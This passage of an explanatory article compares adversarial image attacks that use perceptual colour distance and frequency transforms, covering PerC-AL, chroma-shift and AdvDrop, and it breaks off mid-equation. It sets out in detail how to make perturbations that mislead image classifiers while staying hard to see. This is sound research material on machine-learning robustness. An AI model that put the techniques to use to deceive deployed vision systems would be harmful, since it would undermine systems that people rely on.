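# Adversarial images made less visible by colour distances and frequency transforms: PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH compared

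## Why is a small change in pixel values not the same as an invisible change?

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label, while a person sees nothing wrong with it. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "washer". Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that alterations too slight to notice could change these labels. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) counted over 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since their previous survey, which covered work up to the start of 2018.

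Most methods of making adversarial images limit how much pixel values may change, on the assumption that a small change is invisible. PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH, which appeared between 2019 and 2022, instead use a measure or a transform chosen with human vision in mind.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, slightly altered a photograph of a washing machine, printed the original and the altered versions, and pointed a phone running an image-recognition app at the prints. The app labelled the original "washer" but mislabelled the altered prints, one of them as a "safe", according to Akhtar and colleagues.

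The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if that label is a particular one chosen in advance. The distinction matters most on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, many of them similar. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, whereas a targeted attack can change the label from a dog to an aeroplane. Targeted attacks are harder and generally need larger perturbations. The success rate is the share of test images on which an attack succeeds.

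In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier and can compute its gradients, which measure how much the classifier's error would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. The washing-machine demonstration did not require this access to the app because an image made against one classifier often fools another, an effect called transfer.

### Two ways to measure a perturbation

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A perturbation is the list of differences between the original numbers and the altered ones, and a norm reduces this list to one number. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest difference.

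Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 values. Raising every value by one level gives an L2 norm of √10,000 = 100 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Raising a single pixel by 100 levels and leaving the rest alone also gives an L2 norm of 100, but an L-infinity norm of 100. Nobody would notice the first change, while the second puts a speck on a plain background, and the L2 norm is the same for both. The L-infinity norm has the opposite gap. It equals 10 whether one pixel moves by ten levels or all 10,000 do. (Many papers divide pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1; an L-infinity norm of 0.1 then means about 25 levels.)

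Such small changes can alter a label because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If every value moves by a tiny amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect grows with n, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. They argued that neural networks behave closely enough to this linear model for the same thing to happen.

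### Three attacks on pixel values

Three families of attack that rest on these norms serve as the usual baselines for newer methods.

The gradient-sign attack follows directly from the argument about addition. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the classifier's error J, kept only its sign at each pixel value, and moved every value by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

In the field's best-known illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), this single step changes a classifier's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon". Kurakin and colleagues took many smaller steps of one level each, clipping every value to within ε of the original after each step. They kept ε to 16 levels or fewer because people perceive such perturbations as slight noise, if at all. Papers call this iterated version I-FGSM or BIM. Mądry, Makelov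 and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a general procedure that takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest point inside the permitted region. They started PGD from many random points in that region, found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error, and concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on adversarial images so that it learns to resist them.

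PGD spends a fixed budget. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its L2 form it minimises a sum of two parts, where δ is the perturbation:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The term ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 norm, and f measures how far the image is from getting the label the attacker wants (the target label). A classifier computes a raw score for every label and picks the highest. The term f is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, and it stops falling once the target label leads by a margin kappa (κ). With κ = 0, the image only just gets the target label. With κ = 40, the optimisation continues until the target label leads by 40, which takes a larger perturbation but makes the image more likely to fool other classifiers.

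The constant c sets the balance between the two parts, and finding a good value takes a lot of computation. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but was less effective at keeping the perturbation small. The right value differs between images, so the attack has to search for it each time, and every value it tries needs a new optimisation of up to 10,000 steps.

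*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN, an attack that removes the constant. At each iteration, DDN takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to a set length. That length shrinks by 5% if the current image already fools the classifier and grows by 5% otherwise. The image moves back and forth across the boundary between the right label and a wrong one, and the attack keeps the shortest successful perturbation it finds. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 iterations of DDN took under ten minutes and succeeded on 99.6% of images, with a mean perturbation L2 norm of 0.38 (on the 0-to-1 scale). The Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours and succeeded on all of them, with a mean norm of 0.47.

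### The case against pixel norms

Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures what people find similar, and Mądry and colleagues left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested most directly whether norms match perceived similarity, in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They found that images close in norm can look different, and that images can look alike without being close in norm.

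For the question of closeness, they recruited 399 people online and had each of them label 25 thumbnail images, choosing from ten possible labels. Some participants saw unaltered images. Others saw images with a perturbation designed to fool only a neural network. A further group saw images that were about as close to the originals in norm, but whose perturbation was designed to mislead people as well. The study covered the L2 and L-infinity norms and also L0, which counts how many pixels differ. For L0, a member of the team retouched handwritten digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two norms, an algorithm steered the perturbation towards images with low structural similarity to the original while the norm stayed within the same limit. Sharif and colleagues reported how often people chose the correct label:

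| Size of perturbation | Images | Unaltered | Designed to fool a network | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4 to 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | Small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity = 0.1 | Small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3% is perhaps unsurprising, because a few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another. The photographs are stronger evidence, because at the same L2 norm people were right either 89% or 57% of the time, depending on how the perturbation was arranged. At an L-infinity norm of 0.1, which earlier work had used, even the perturbations aimed only at the network lowered people's accuracy significantly.

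These limits were generous, however. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in the literature and settled on 6 by trial. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and an L2 norm of 6 spread evenly over such an image moves every value by about 28 levels out of 255. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from Mądry's group, which also supplied the classifier in the user study, Rony and colleagues needed a mean L2 norm of only 0.67, about a ninth as much. The user study therefore shows that a norm limit leaves room for conspicuous changes, but not that attacks which minimise the norm produce them, and Sharif and colleagues cautioned against reading it that way. But choosing the right label is a lenient test of invisibility, because a person can recognise a dog in a noisy image and still see the noise.

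Images that look alike can also be far apart in norm. Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly changes nearly every pixel value, but the photograph still looks much the same to a person. Sharif and colleagues measured two such changes from earlier work, which caused a dog to be misclassified as a cat and a horse as a truck. The L2 norms were at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4, and the L-infinity norms were at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. An attack confined to small norms could not find these images, and a defence trained only against small norms gives little protection from them.

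Random noise shows the same weakness. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) showed that a handwritten digit can be closer in L2 distance to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. He explains that norms remain in use because they are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Research on them continues, as in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which studies attacks limited by the sum of all pixel changes.

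### What the norms leave out

The L2 and L-infinity norms depend only on the sizes of the changes. Shuffling the changes among the pixels, or flipping some from plus to minus, leaves both norms the same but may alter what a person sees.

A perturbation's norm does not capture its spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. Low frequencies carry coarse shapes, such as the outline of an animal or the gradual darkening of a sky, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur, grain and sharp edges. Raising every pixel by three levels is a change of the lowest frequency. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by three levels, like a chessboard, is a change of the highest frequency but has the same norm. People are most sensitive to contrast in patterns of medium fineness and much less sensitive to it in very fine ones, so the chessboard tends to blur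 into an even tone at a normal viewing distance. Visibility also depends on the surroundings, and fine noise is much easier to spot in a clear sky than in foliage.

The size of a change in pixel values also doesn't account for colour, which affects how visible the change is. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, took a plain patch of saturated green and added random noise of up to 15 levels, once to the green values and once to the blue. The noise was numerically identical in both cases, but it was visible only in the green channel.

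### Scores for image quality

Researchers who compare attacks usually report several scores alongside the norms, and four of them recur.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. A higher value means the images are closer. As Rony and colleagues noted, PSNR is another form of the L2 norm, and for images of the same size, both measures always rank perturbations in the same order.

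The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of variation in matching regions of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. It matches human judgement better than a norm does, but not reliably. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

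Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and adds up the differences between its internal features, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted copies is closer to an original. A lower score means the images are more alike. Because LPIPS relies on a network, an attack can distort the score as well as the label. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, used PGD to make adversarial images against the network VGG-16, then added the same perturbations to pictures they weren't made for, where they mostly failed to change the label. When LPIPS used VGG-16 features, scores tended to be higher for the adversarial images than for these decoys, each compared with its own original. With features from another network, AlexNet, the difference almost vanished. An LPIPS score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which network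 it used.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the mean and spread of their network features, and a lower value means the sets are closer. Because FID describes whole sets, it can be low even if a few pictures are badly altered.

### Three alternatives

PerC-AL (Zhao et al.) lets the pixel norms grow and instead minimises a colour distance computed with CIEDE2000, the international standard formula for how different two colours look. AdvDrop uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite blocks of pixels as sums of coarse and fine patterns, then removes detail by rounding the coefficients of those patterns more coarsely. SSAH uses a wavelet transform to isolate the coarse part of the image and penalises any change to it, which steers the perturbation into fine detail.

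## How does PerC-AL use colour distance to hide large pixel changes?

PerC-AL measures how visible a change is with CIEDE2000, a colour-distance formula from industry, where manufacturers may need to check whether two samples of paint or cloth will look the same. Zhao and colleagues use it in place of the L2 norm used in earlier attacks. This lets pixel values change a lot, as long as the colours still look much the same.

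### CIELAB: lightness, chroma and hue

Equal steps in red, green and blue values do not look equally large. According to *Colorimetry* (2014), published by the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), equal distances in the CIE's early colour spaces do not represent equally perceptible differences either, so it standardised two more uniform spaces.

One of these is CIELAB, which dates from 1976. It describes a colour by three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The coordinate a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

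Converting a pixel to CIELAB takes two steps. The first turns the stored values into amounts of light and forms three weighted sums of them, X, Y and Z. Y is the luminance, to which green contributes about 72%, red 21% and blue only 7%. The second step is nonlinear. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, set it out as follows:

L* = 116 · f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

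a* = 500 · [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b* = 200 · [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the values for white, and f is the cube root, except very close to black, where it is a straight line. The cube root accounts for a little extra light being easier to notice on a dark surface than on a bright one.

The coordinates a* and b* can also be written as a distance and an angle. The distance from the grey axis, √(a*² + b*²), is the chroma, or strength of the colour. It is 0 for grey and exceeds 100 for the most vivid colours on an ordinary screen. The angle is the hue, with red near 0°, yellow near 90°, green near 180° and blue near 270°. CIEDE2000 works with lightness, chroma and hue because people's tolerance for a difference depends on which of the three has changed.

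### The CIEDE2000 formula

The simplest colour difference is the straight-line distance between two points in CIELAB. It turned out to overstate differences between vivid colours, and in 2001 the CIE published CIEDE2000 to correct this and other faults. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, give the equations in full. With three adjustable factors at their usual value of 1, the difference is

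ΔE = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H) ]

ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The formula divides each difference by its own S, which is larger for colours where people tolerate larger differences, so the same difference counts for less there.

The lightness divisor depends on the mean lightness L̄ of the two colours:

S_L = 1 + 0.015 · (L̄ − 50)² / √(20 + (L̄ − 50)²)

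It equals 1 for medium tones and rises to about 1.75 at black and white.

The chroma divisor, S_C = 1 + 0.045 · C̄′, matters most to PerC-AL. C̄′ is the mean chroma of the two colours being compared. The divisor is 1 for two greys and about 6 at a mean chroma of 113, so a change in the strength of a colour that vivid counts only about a sixth as much as the same change to a grey.

Hue is an angle, and turning it by one degree changes a vivid colour much more than a greyish one. The formula therefore converts the angle Δh′ into a distance, ΔH′ = 2 · √(C₁′C₂′) · sin(Δh′/2), and divides it by S_H = 1 + 0.015 · C̄′ · T. The factor T is a sum of cosines of the mean hue, which makes the tolerance wider for some hues than for others.

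The correction R_T links the chroma and hue differences, and is close to zero except for blues, around a hue of 275°. The prime marks indicate another correction: the formula first stretches a*, by up to half, for colours close to grey. This makes small red or green tints in a grey count for more.

By convention, a colour difference of 1 is about the smallest an observer can notice. Sharma and colleagues note that the equations apply only to small differences. BSI, the British standards body, says the published standard covers displays only where they simulate objects that reflect or transmit light.

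### The green patch, worked through

Noise on Zhao and colleagues' patch of saturated green was visible in the green channel but not in the blue. The patch has RGB values of (15, 240, 15), and in CIELAB its lightness is 83.2, its chroma 113.0 and its hue 136°. The table applies the formula to an increase of 15 levels in either the green or the blue channel. Each entry gives the raw difference, the divisor and the result.

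| Change | Lightness | Chroma | Hue | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 240 to 255 | 4.65 ÷ 1.53 = 3.04 | 5.49 ÷ 6.21 = 0.88 | 0.05 ÷ 3.34 = 0.01 | 3.2 |
| Blue, 15 to 30 | 0.03 ÷ 1.49 = 0.02 | 1.75 ÷ 6.05 = 0.29 | 1.26 ÷ 3.27 = 0.38 | 0.5 |

Downward steps of 15 give colour distances of 3.4 for green and 0.3 for blue. The green steps are well above the conventional threshold of 1 and the blue steps are well below it, which matches what a viewer sees in the patch.

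The difference arises partly because screens encode light so that a step near the top of the range adds far more light than a step near the bottom. Raising green from 240 to 255 adds about 16 times as large a share of the channel's full output as raising blue from 15 to 30, and green light counts ten times as much as blue towards luminance. In plain CIELAB distance, the upward green step measures 7.2 and the upward blue step 2.2, a ratio of about three. CIEDE2000 raises the ratio to more than six because the blue step changes only chroma and hue, and the formula divides both differences by large numbers when a colour is this vivid.

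Changes in blue are easier to see on a grey background than on the green patch. Raising the blue value of a mid-grey pixel (128, 128, 128) by 15 levels gives a CIEDE2000 difference of about 7.7, roughly 16 times the figure for the green patch. Raising its green value by the same amount gives about 11.4. Blue noise is therefore not always hard to see, so an attack has to work out which changes will show at each pixel.

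### PerC-C&W: a new penalty in an old attack

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours, but an attack needs one number for a whole image. Zhao and colleagues computed this difference between each pixel and its original, then combined the differences into C2, their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Their test images measured 299 by 299 pixels, so a difference of exactly 1 at every pixel would give a C2 of 299.

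Their first attack, PerC-C&W, is the Carlini-Wagner attack with C2 in place of the squared L2 norm. It minimises

C2(x, x′) + c · f(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and f measures, as before, how far the image is from fooling the classifier. The gradient of C2 steers the optimisation away from conspicuous colour changes and leaves it free to make large inconspicuous ones.

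PerC-C&W inherits the slow search for the constant c. For each image, the attack tries several values, halving the remaining range each time. Zhao and colleagues also had to choose a starting value, and they tried five, from 0.01 to 100, which multiplied the work by five.

The colour penalty hardly helped when computation was limited. In targeted attacks, three values of c with 100 iterations each gave a mean C2 of 150, against 160 for the original Carlini-Wagner attack. With nine values and 1,000 iterations each, the means were 68 and 114. The colour penalty therefore works only after thousands of iterations per image. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is a particular obstacle to adversarial training, which constantly needs new adversarial images.

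### PerC-AL, step by step

PerC-AL removes the constant by never adding the two aims together. Its full name is "perceptual color distance alternating loss", and at each iteration it pursues either misclassification or a smaller colour difference, according to the label that the current image gets. It starts from the original image with a perturbation δ of zero, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the classifier on the current image.
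2. If the image is not yet adversarial, compute the gradient of the classification error, scale it to a set length and add it to δ in the direction that favours the target label. (In an untargeted attack, the step goes away from the right label.)
3. If the image is already adversarial, compute the gradient of C2 instead, scale it to a set length and move δ in the direction that reduces C2.
4. Add δ to the original image, clip every value to the permitted range and round it to one of the levels that an 8-bit image file can store.

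At the end, the attack returns the adversarial image with the smallest C2 among all those it has passed through.

Once the image has the wrong label, the colour steps move it back towards the original until it regains the right one. A classification step then pushes it out again, usually at a slightly different place. Over many crossings, the attack finds points on the boundary between labels that are closer to the original in colour. Classification steps shrink from a length of 1 to 0.01 (an L2 norm on the 0-to-1 scale), and in targeted attacks the colour steps shrink from 0.5 to 0.05, so the search becomes finer as it proceeds.

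Zhao and colleagues took the idea of crossing the boundary repeatedly from DDN. To return towards the original image, DDN shortens the whole perturbation by a fixed percentage, preserving its pattern. PerC-AL instead changes the pattern by following the gradient of C2. Because C2 squares each pixel's colour difference, this gradient is strongest at pixels whose colour has changed most visibly. A conspicuous tint on a grey wall therefore shrinks quickly, while a less visible blue change in a bright green leaf hardly shrinks.

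An optimiser can find a perturbation with values such as a third of a level, which are lost when the image is saved as an ordinary file. PerC-AL rounds the image in the fourth step, before it checks the label, so the image it returns still fools the classifier once saved.

### Results against the classifier it was made for

Zhao and colleagues tested white-box attacks on Inception v3, a widely used classifier, with 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial images, whose labels match those of ImageNet. Every method succeeded on every image when the image only had to cross the boundary. The table shows mean perturbation sizes for targeted attacks, with L2 calculated from pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and L-infinity given in levels out of 255.

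| Attack | Iterations | L2 | L-infinity | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | varies | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| PerC-AL | 100 | 1.30 | 11.98 | 69.49 |
| PerC-AL | 1,000 | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

At the same number of iterations, PerC-AL's C2 was roughly half of DDN's, but its L2 norm was 38% larger and its L-infinity norm more than twice as large. PerC-AL was also faster than PerC-C&W, bringing C2 almost as low in 100 iterations as PerC-C&W did in 9,000. Untargeted attacks, which are easier, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale: PerC-AL had a C2 of 26.62 and an L2 norm of 0.51, compared with 46.51 and 0.32 for DDN.

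The largest single change grew from 12 to 17 levels as PerC-AL ran longer, even though L2 and C2 both fell. More iterations seem to let the attack concentrate its changes where the formula gives them least weight. I-FGSM, by contrast, moves no value by more than about 1.6 levels on average, but it changes nearly all of them and has the highest C2 in the table.

These figures show that the optimisation works, but not whether people see less of the change, because PerC-AL minimises C2 directly. The absolute values are also small. Dividing by 299 gives a typical colour difference per pixel of 0.19 for a C2 of 57 and 0.37 for DDN's 112. Both are below the conventional threshold of 1, though an average over the image can hide a few conspicuous pixels. Zhao and colleagues said that the advantage over RGB attacks may not be great for small perturbations.

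They expected colour distance to matter more when the image has to fool the classifier by a wide margin, so they repeated the untargeted attacks with a confidence margin κ of 20 and 40.

| Attack | C2 at κ = 20 | C2 at κ = 40 | Success rate at κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 375.74 | 576.06 | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 159.00 | 241.92 | 100% |
| DDN | 150.68 | 238.37 | 98.1% |
| PerC-C&W | 90.86 | 136.22 | 100% |
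| PerC-AL | 75.43 | 115.17 | 100% |

At κ = 40, the Carlini-Wagner attack's typical colour difference is about 0.8 per pixel, close enough to the threshold for many parts of an image to exceed it. PerC-AL's is a little under 0.4. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which the Carlini-Wagner and DDN images have visible noise and the PerC images look cleaner, but their only evidence on visibility is such examples, which they chose themselves. They also used the high-confidence images in tests of compression and transfer, where the PerC attacks generally did better than Carlini-Wagner and DDN.

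### Pitfalls in the formula, and a rival optimiser

CIEDE2000 is easy to program incorrectly. Sharma and colleagues collected implementations from the internet and found that all of them reproduced the official worked examples but gave different results for other colours. Most made a mistake when averaging two hues. Hue is circular, so the average of 350° and 10° should be 0°, not 180°. Sharma and colleagues published 34 pairs of colours designed to expose such mistakes.

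They also found that the formula itself has small jumps, where a tiny change in one colour abruptly changes the result. The largest occurs when two hues lie on opposite sides of the colour circle. An attack that follows gradients could in principle go wrong at these jumps, but a small perturbation can produce opposite hues only when both colours are almost grey.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Rony and colleagues, who had devised DDN, introduced a rival optimiser that can also minimise CIEDE2000 but handles the troublesome constant differently. They observed that attacks that add a penalty, such as Carlini-Wagner, work with almost any distance but are slow, while attacks such as DDN are fast but depend on the properties of one particular distance. To combine speed with flexibility, they used the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for minimising one quantity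 while keeping another within a limit.

Here the quantity to minimise is the distance from the original image. The limit is that g, the right label's score minus the highest other score, must not be above zero. The textbook version of the method gives g a weight μ and updates the weight during the optimisation:

μ ← max(0, μ + ρ · g)

where ρ is a positive number that sets how fast the weight changes. While the classifier still gives the right label, g is positive, so μ rises and the optimisation puts more effort into fooling the classifier. Once the image fools it with room to spare, g is negative, so μ falls and the distance matters more. The weight thus settles at a suitable value for each image within a single run, where Carlini-Wagner needs a new run for every value it tries. PerC-AL switches completely from one aim to the other at each iteration, whereas this method shifts the balance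 by degrees.

### Texture, and the problem of grey

CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with its own original, so it doesn't account for noise being harder to see in foliage than in a clear sky. Zhao and colleagues addressed this in a variant of PerC-AL. For each pixel, they computed the standard deviation of the values in the surrounding 3-by-3 square, a simple measure of texture, and scaled it to a number σ between 0 and 1. The variant multiplies each colour difference by (1 − σ) before computing C2, so a difference counts in full where the image is perfectly smooth and counts less as texture increases, until it hardly counts at all.

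They illustrated the variant with one photograph, in which the perturbation moved from the smooth areas to the textured ones, and left a fuller study to later work. Combining the two ideas makes sense because attacks that rely on texture alone have trouble with smooth areas such as skies, floors and walls, where colour distance can hide changes if the colour is vivid.

Neither idea helps with a smooth area of dull colour, such as an overcast sky or a concrete wall. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks, like ordinary RGB attacks, perform poorly there. A grey pixel has a chroma near zero, so S_C is close to 1 and a tint counts in full. The stretching of a* makes red and green tints count for even more. The texture weighting doesn't help either, because σ is near zero in a smooth area. An attack can at most move its changes to more suitable parts of the picture, if there are any.

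### A simpler distance, with attention to edges

Bassett and colleagues chose the older straight-line distance in CIELAB over CIEDE2000. They acknowledged that CIEDE2000 corrects some of the older measure's inaccuracies, but its equations are complicated and do not correspond to a straight-line distance in any colour space. With CIELAB distance, they could limit how far each pixel's colour moves and compute the best change directly, using little more computation than the gradient-sign attack.

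The colour-aware attack converts the image to CIELAB and computes the gradient of the classification error there. It then moves every pixel by the same CIELAB distance α, in the direction given by that pixel's gradient. In a photograph of a white dog on grass, the attack changed mainly the red values of the grass, changed the blue less, and left the dominant green comparatively alone. There was no such pattern on the dog, where the three channels are about equal. Both results match what the green and grey patches would suggest.

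A second version also multiplies α at each pixel by the output of an edge detector, so that pixels in smooth areas barely change. On 100 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, the colour-aware attack succeeded every time, both untargeted and with "coffee mug" as the target. The edge-aware version succeeded on 91% in both settings. Ten iterations took 0.35 and 0.36 seconds on a graphics processor, against 0.29 for the gradient-sign attack.

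These methods are fast, but like the gradient-sign attack, they use a fixed allowance of change and do not look for the smallest change that works. On a photograph of a submarine, the colour-aware perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.83, over seven times PerC-AL's mean in untargeted attacks on the same network. Bassett and colleagues could see traces of it in the sky, and only the version with edges left no visible traces there. Colour distance alone therefore failed to hide the changes in a smooth area here too, though the perturbation was much larger than PerC-AL's.

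They used NIMA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality, as a broader test of visibility. The version with edges changed the predicted ratings least. They did not run a study with viewers, which would have been stronger evidence.

### Changing only the colour, or mainly the brightness

Other attacks split the image into brightness and colour and treat the two differently. Image and video compression does the same. It stores brightness, or luminance, in one channel (Y) and colour in two (U and V), and compresses the colour channels more because people notice losses in them less.

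Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, shifted the colours in an image without changing its luminance. The attack uses gradient-based optimisation to find small horizontal and vertical shifts for each pixel that fool the classifier. Each pixel takes its U and V values from the shifted position, blended from the four nearest pixels. The outlines of objects depend on luminance, so they stay in place while the colours spread slightly across them. The attack needs no limit on a norm because it can only rearrange colours already in the picture. One version keeps every shift below one pixel in each direction.

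In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with the competition photographs, the unrestricted version succeeded on 96.1%, with a mean LPIPS distance of 0.009, and the version with shifts below one pixel succeeded on 86.8%, with a mean of 0.008. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on all of them, with a mean of 0.013. Aydin and colleagues excluded 97 of the 1,000 photographs from these results for having too little colour. Grey hinders this attack more than it hinders PerC-AL, because shifting the colour channels of a grey picture changes nothing.

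Aydin and colleagues showed 77 participants pairs of images based on ten photographs, with no time limit, and asked whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants called identical pairs the same 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the colour-shifted images and 51% for an earlier attack that shifts all the channels together. The colour shifts were hard to spot, though people sometimes noticed them, and ten photographs are a small sample.

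Converting every image to greyscale before classifying it is also an obvious defence against an attack confined to colour. However, Aydin and colleagues found that this lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered competition photographs from 92.6% to 79.5%.

Aksoy and Temizel (2019) had made the opposite choice two years earlier in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, although Temizel is an author of both papers. They argued that coloured speckle makes adversarial noise distracting, and that classifiers depend mostly on shape and texture, which luminance carries. Their method takes the perturbation from any existing attack, multiplies its colour components (U and V) by a factor between 0 and 1, and fades the whole perturbation towards the edges of the picture. If the resulting image still fools the classifier, the method weakens the underlying attack and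 tries again.

Across three attacks and three networks, this lowered the L2 norm by between 6% and 41%, with an average of 22%. Part of the gain came from the fading. In the best case, a gradient-sign attack on the network ResNet50, the fading alone reduced the norm from 40.8 to 30.2, and scaling down the colour noise reduced it further to 24.0. For the same attack on Inception v3, scaling down the colour noise gave a larger norm than fading alone. Aksoy and Temizel measured their success in L2, so their evidence that the images look better is the examples they printed.

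Judging by CIEDE2000, colour changes are less visible in some parts of an image and brightness changes in others. On the vivid green patch, a blue step of 15 levels gives a difference of only 0.5. On mid-grey, the same step gives 7.7. Raising red, green and blue together by 15 on mid-grey, which changes the brightness without adding a tint, gives only about 5.4, even though the L2 norm is √3 times as large. A fixed rule that favours colour or brightness everywhere will therefore be wrong for some pixels, whereas PerC-AL can choose for each pixel separately.

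## How does AdvDrop fool a classifier by removing detail?

Whereas PerC-AL sets pixel values directly, AdvDrop rounds away some of the image's detail, much as JPEG compression does. It adjusts how coarsely it rounds each kind of detail until the classifier gets the label wrong. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the attack in *AdvDrop*. They started from the fact that people easily recognise objects in cartoons, which leave out most details, and asked whether a classifier would fail on an image that had lost only a little detail.

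### The discrete cosine transform

JPEG and AdvDrop both divide an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The DCT rewrites the block's 64 pixel values as a sum of 64 fixed patterns. Each pattern is a cosine wave running across the block multiplied by another running down it. The transform produces 64 coefficients, which give the amount of each pattern in the block. For the pattern numbered (u, v), with u and v from 0 to 7, the coefficient is

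F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ p(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and p(x, y) is a pixel's value minus 128, so mid-grey counts as zero. C is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. Larger values of u and v correspond to finer patterns.

Pattern (0, 0) is flat, and its coefficient is eight times the block's average. If every pixel in a block is 150, the average after the subtraction is 22, so this coefficient is 176 and the other 63 are zero. If the pixels in a mid-grey block alternate like a chessboard between three levels above mid-grey and three below, the average is zero. The largest coefficient, about 20, is then for the finest pattern, (7, 7), and all the others are below 7 in size.

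The transform itself loses no information, because an inverse DCT recovers the pixels exactly. With the scaling above, any change to the coefficients has the same L2 norm as the change it causes in the pixels.

### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG separates brightness from colour, applies the DCT to every block and rounds the coefficients, as Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *DCT-Shield*. Most of the reduction in file size comes from the rounding. A quantisation table lists a step size for each of the 64 patterns. JPEG divides each coefficient by its step and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the file, a program multiplies the whole numbers by the same steps and applies the inverse DCT.

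The steps are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones, because people notice the loss of fine detail less. The JPEG standard's example table for brightness has a step of 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest. Rounding to a multiple of 16 changes the coefficient by at most 8, which shifts the brightness of the whole block by no more than one level. Rounding to a multiple of 99 turns the chessboard's coefficient of 20 into zero, so the chessboard disappears. The quality setting in a photo program scales the whole table, and lower quality means larger steps.

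### Turning the table into an attack

JPEG's table does not depend on what is in the picture. AdvDrop searches for a table q that makes the classifier fail on one particular image. If D is the DCT, D⁻¹ its inverse and Q the rounding, the attack solves

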